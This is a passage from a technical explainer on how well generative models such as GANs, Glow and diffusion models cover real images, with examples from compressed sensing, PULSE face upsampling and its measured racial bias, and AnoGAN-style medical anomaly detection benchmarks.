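For generators with a common type of activation function (ReLU), they prove that the error is very probably at most

‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 min ‖G(z) − x‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

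where ẑ is the code that the search finds and ε is how far its fit to the measurements falls short of the best possible. The number of random measurements this takes grows in proportion to k d log n, for k latent numbers, d layers and n pixel values.

The term with the factor 6 contains the distance from the true image to the generator manifold, called the *representation error*. More measurements cannot remove this error, because the answer is always on the manifold. If we used generator A, which makes only the upper half of the circle, and measured both pixels of the real point at the bottom exactly, the answer would still be 1.41 away from that point.

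This guarantee can be useless even for a strong GAN. StyleGAN-XL's closest output is typically about 64 away from an ImageNet photograph with 196,608 values, so the theorem would guarantee only an error below 384. Guessing a plain grey image would give a tighter bound, because grey is never more than 222 away from any image. Actual errors can be much smaller than the theorem's bound, but not smaller than the distance of about 64 to the closest output.

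The experiments showed the same limit. On new CelebA faces with 12,288 values each, a DCGAN gave reasonable results from 500 measurements, while Lasso's were quite blurry. But the DCGAN's results then stopped improving, and Lasso was more accurate with more than 5,000 measurements. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, a variational autoencoder with 20 latent numbers did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso did with 400. The autoencoder stopped improving after 100 measurements, and Lasso was more accurate with more than 500.

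Two controls suggest that gaps in the generator's coverage were the main cause of the error. The search needed very few measurements to recover the generator's own images almost perfectly. When Bora and colleagues gave it complete photographs of real faces, the average squared error per pixel was still 0.020, about 70% of the 0.028 it reached with 500 measurements.

#### Models that can produce every image

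In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) avoided representation error by using Glow, which has a latent code for every possible image. They started each search at z = 0, the most probable code. On new CelebA faces, Glow was more accurate than Lasso, a DCGAN and a progressive GAN over a wide range of measurement counts, and the GANs quickly stopped improving as measurements were added.

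Another test used FFHQ faces with features that are rare in CelebA. The progressive GAN failed completely to reproduce darker skin and accessories. In another example, the DCGAN removed a man's glasses and beard. Glow kept such features, though its accuracy fell slightly on these faces.

Glow satisfies the coverage claim trivially, because its manifold is the whole space of images, including all the bad ones. It therefore has to use probability to choose between images that fit the measurements. Asim and colleagues analyse a simplified linear version, in which σᵢ measures how strongly the i-th latent direction changes the image, and the directions are ordered from strongest to weakest. With m random measurements, the expected squared error is at least the sum of σᵢ² over all i > m, which is the error of the best possible model with m dimensions. The expected squared error is at most m times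 the sum of σᵢ² over all i > m − 2. If the σᵢ fall quickly enough, each new measurement has roughly the effect of adding a dimension to the model, whereas a GAN's dimension is fixed. Recovery is slow, however, taking about 11 minutes on a graphics processor for one image of 128 by 128 pixels.

### Sharpening faces with PULSE

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) makes sharp versions of blurry photographs by searching the manifold of a StyleGAN trained on faces for a face that matches the blurry input when shrunk to the same size. It lets StyleGAN's 18 style codes differ slightly, so it searches a somewhat larger set than the GAN's own manifold. At its most extreme, it turns a 16 by 16 pixel image into a 1,024 by 1,024 one, producing more than three million colour values from 768.

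In a test that enlarged faces eightfold, 40 people rated how good the images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs and well above the 2.92 for the next-best method.

PULSE can work without full coverage, because the generator manifold only has to contain some face that shrinks to the same blurry image as the original. But that face may belong to a different person. Menon and colleagues show clearly different faces that all shrink to the same input, and they argue that the goal should be a realistic face that fits the input, since the input cannot determine the original.

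They also noticed racial bias when they used PULSE on photographs outside their test set. In theory, the manifold of natural images always contains a matching face, because the original photograph is on it, but the generator's manifold may not contain one. They ran PULSE five times on each photograph from FairFace, a collection with balanced racial groups. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White faces and between 87.0% and 90.2% of faces in the other five groups.

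Menon and colleagues mainly suspect that StyleGAN itself, rather than these differences, causes the bias. A match can still show a person of the wrong race, and searching a different region of codes or starting from more random codes made no difference. They cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were White and 10.1% were Black. When many faces fit an input, the search tends to find a kind that the GAN makes often. A GAN that had perfectly learned a mostly White training set would have the same bias, so the bias does not have to be a failure of the density claim. Menon and colleagues add that mode collapse may make it worse.

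### Detecting disease with AnoGAN

Hospitals have many scans of healthy people but few examples of each rare disease. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, trained a DCGAN on a million small patches from 270 scans of healthy retinas. Their method, AnoGAN, runs 500 steps of inversion on each new patch x and then calculates the score

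A(x) = 0.9 R(x) + 0.1 D(x)

R(x) is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between x and the closest output found. D(x) is the same sum for features from a middle layer of the discriminator. A high score suggests disease, and the pixel differences show where it might be.

The test set for AnoGAN contained 8,192 patches from 10 healthy scans and 10 that showed fluid in the retina. AnoGAN's AUROC was 89%, compared with 73% for an autoencoder with adversarial training. At the best threshold, it flagged 73% of the patches with fluid and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. It also marked small bright spots, another kind of lesion, although nobody had labelled them. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 20 scans.

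Running a search for every image is slow. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes successors that replace the search with an encoder, a network that predicts the code directly. One of them, f-AnoGAN, trains a GAN on healthy images and then trains an encoder for it (*GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications*, 2024). The encoder saves time but does not change the generator manifold, so it cannot improve coverage.

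#### Comparison with newer methods

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MedIAnomaly*, compared thirty methods on seven collections of medical images. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Images | f-AnoGAN | Simple autoencoder | AutoDDPM (diffusion) | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 80.8% | 67.5% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 74.7% | 56.4% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
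| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | 84.4% | 85.9% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| Brain scans (BraTS2021) | 85.1% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Retinal photographs (LAG) | 80.8% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 85.6% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 73.9% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 80.7% |
| Tissue under a microscope (Camelyon16) | 42.5% | 36.8% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

f-AnoGAN never had the highest AUROC, but it came close on two collections and beat the diffusion model on four. It did have the highest average precision, another measure of accuracy, on BraTS2021, and *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists it as the best earlier method there by that measure.

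It was much worse at locating the tumours. Its average precision for individual pixels on BraTS2021 was 23.7%, compared with 63.0% for using each pixel's brightness as the score. Its good result for whole images may therefore not come from finding tumours. Cai and colleagues warn that tumours are more common in central slices of the brain, which could bias the scores for whole images.

They also question some older tests. On a public collection of the same kind of retinal scan that AnoGAN used, their simple autoencoder reached 96.4%, compared with the 85.1% that earlier work reported for f-AnoGAN. They consider that collection too easy because the diseases visibly distort the layers of the retina. AnoGAN's 89% came from different scans, but visible distortions may have helped there too.

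### Why it can work on medical scans

Distance to the manifold did not separate outliers from photographs of herons, but medical scans vary less. Schlegl and colleagues cropped each scan to the retina and flattened it, so its layers always had about the same position and shape. Face photographs are aligned in a similar way, which probably helped face GANs come closer to real faces than other GANs came to the images they were trained on.

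A chest X-ray with a lesion is mostly a normal X-ray, so its texture adds about as much reconstruction error as a healthy one's. If the lesion covers 5% of the image and has a squared error of 0.1 there, it adds 0.005 to the image's average error. If the errors of healthy images have a standard deviation of 0.002, the image with the lesion will have a larger error than a healthy one about 96% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, as it might be for more varied pictures, this falls to 64%.

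Poor coverage can even help if the generator fails on lesions and not on healthy tissue. When Cai and colleagues shortened their autoencoder's latent code from 128 numbers to 4, its AUROC rose by more than 12 percentage points on both sets of chest X-rays and by 7 on retinal photographs. A longer code lets the model reproduce lesions it has never seen. Brain scans, which vary more, needed 16 to 32 numbers. The autoencoder did best with a long code on skin lesions, where the abnormal images belong to entirely different categories. These results are for autoencoders, but a GAN's latent code limits its output in a similar way.

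Microscope images of tissue lack these advantages. Disease changes the shapes of cells throughout the image, so the difference is in the fine detail that GANs reproduce poorly. f-AnoGAN's 42.5% is worse than chance, so healthy tissue tended to get higher anomaly scores than diseased tissue. The order of distances was reversed in much the same way for street numbers and single-colour images.

### Remedies for missing coverage

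Methods that improve coverage have to allow solutions outside the generator's manifold. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) describes one group of these methods, which enlarge the latent space either in training or during the search. The expanded space W+ does this for StyleGAN, but it also admits images that the GAN would never generate.

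The *image-adaptive GAN* also changes the generator's weights to fit each set of measurements. Asim and colleagues compare this to fitting an untrained network to a single image, except that it starts from the trained GAN. Untrained networks can reproduce practically any natural image this way, so the representation error almost disappears. But the GAN's training then influences the answer mainly through the starting point, and with few measurements the network could produce an unrealistic image that still fits them. In Asim and colleagues' tests, Glow was more accurate than the image-adaptive GAN over a wide range of measurement counts.

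*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) lists another option, which is to allow *sparse deviations*. The answer is then G(z) + ν, where the correction ν may change only a few pixels or a few simple components of the image. This would add a missing earring to a face that the generator otherwise reproduces well, but it would not turn one bird into another, because almost every pixel would have to change.

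Better coverage does not always improve anomaly detection. If changing the weights or adding a correction let the model reproduce a tumour, the tumour would no longer show up as a reconstruction error.

### The move to diffusion models

Bar and colleagues say that image restoration increasingly relies on diffusion models. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* notes that these models have support on the whole space of images, so no thin manifold limits what they can recover. Diffusion models are usually slow, but Bar and colleagues list newer versions that sharpen an image in a single step.

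Diffusion models have also overtaken GANs in much of medical anomaly detection. They add noise to a scan to destroy any lesion, then remove the noise to get a healthy version to compare with the original. *MedDiff-FM* (2024) reports much better results than earlier detectors on liver scans. It used a large amount of noise because smaller amounts left the tumours intact. *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that its diffusion method located lesions in brain scans and breast ultrasound more accurately than f-AnoGAN and other earlier methods.

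These methods depend heavily on the type of noise. On one set of chest X-rays, Cai and colleagues found that a diffusion detector had an AUROC of 52.3% with ordinary Gaussian noise and 79.4% with patchy noise. They suggest that the noise has to resemble the disease, which would explain why even the simple autoencoder beat the diffusion models on retinal photographs.

GANs are still useful when speed matters. *Generative modelling for mass-mapping with fast uncertainty quantification* (Whitney, Liaudat and colleagues, 2025) uses one to map dark matter from the way its gravity distorts images of distant galaxies. The GAN takes the measurements as input and produces a possible map directly, without searching a manifold. Each map takes less than a second, compared with about 10 minutes for a method related to diffusion models, with similar accuracy. Astronomers can estimate the uncertainty from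 the differences between many of these maps. This requires the GAN to produce the possible maps in the right proportions, which is a form of the density claim, so Whitney and colleagues changed the training to prevent mode collapse.
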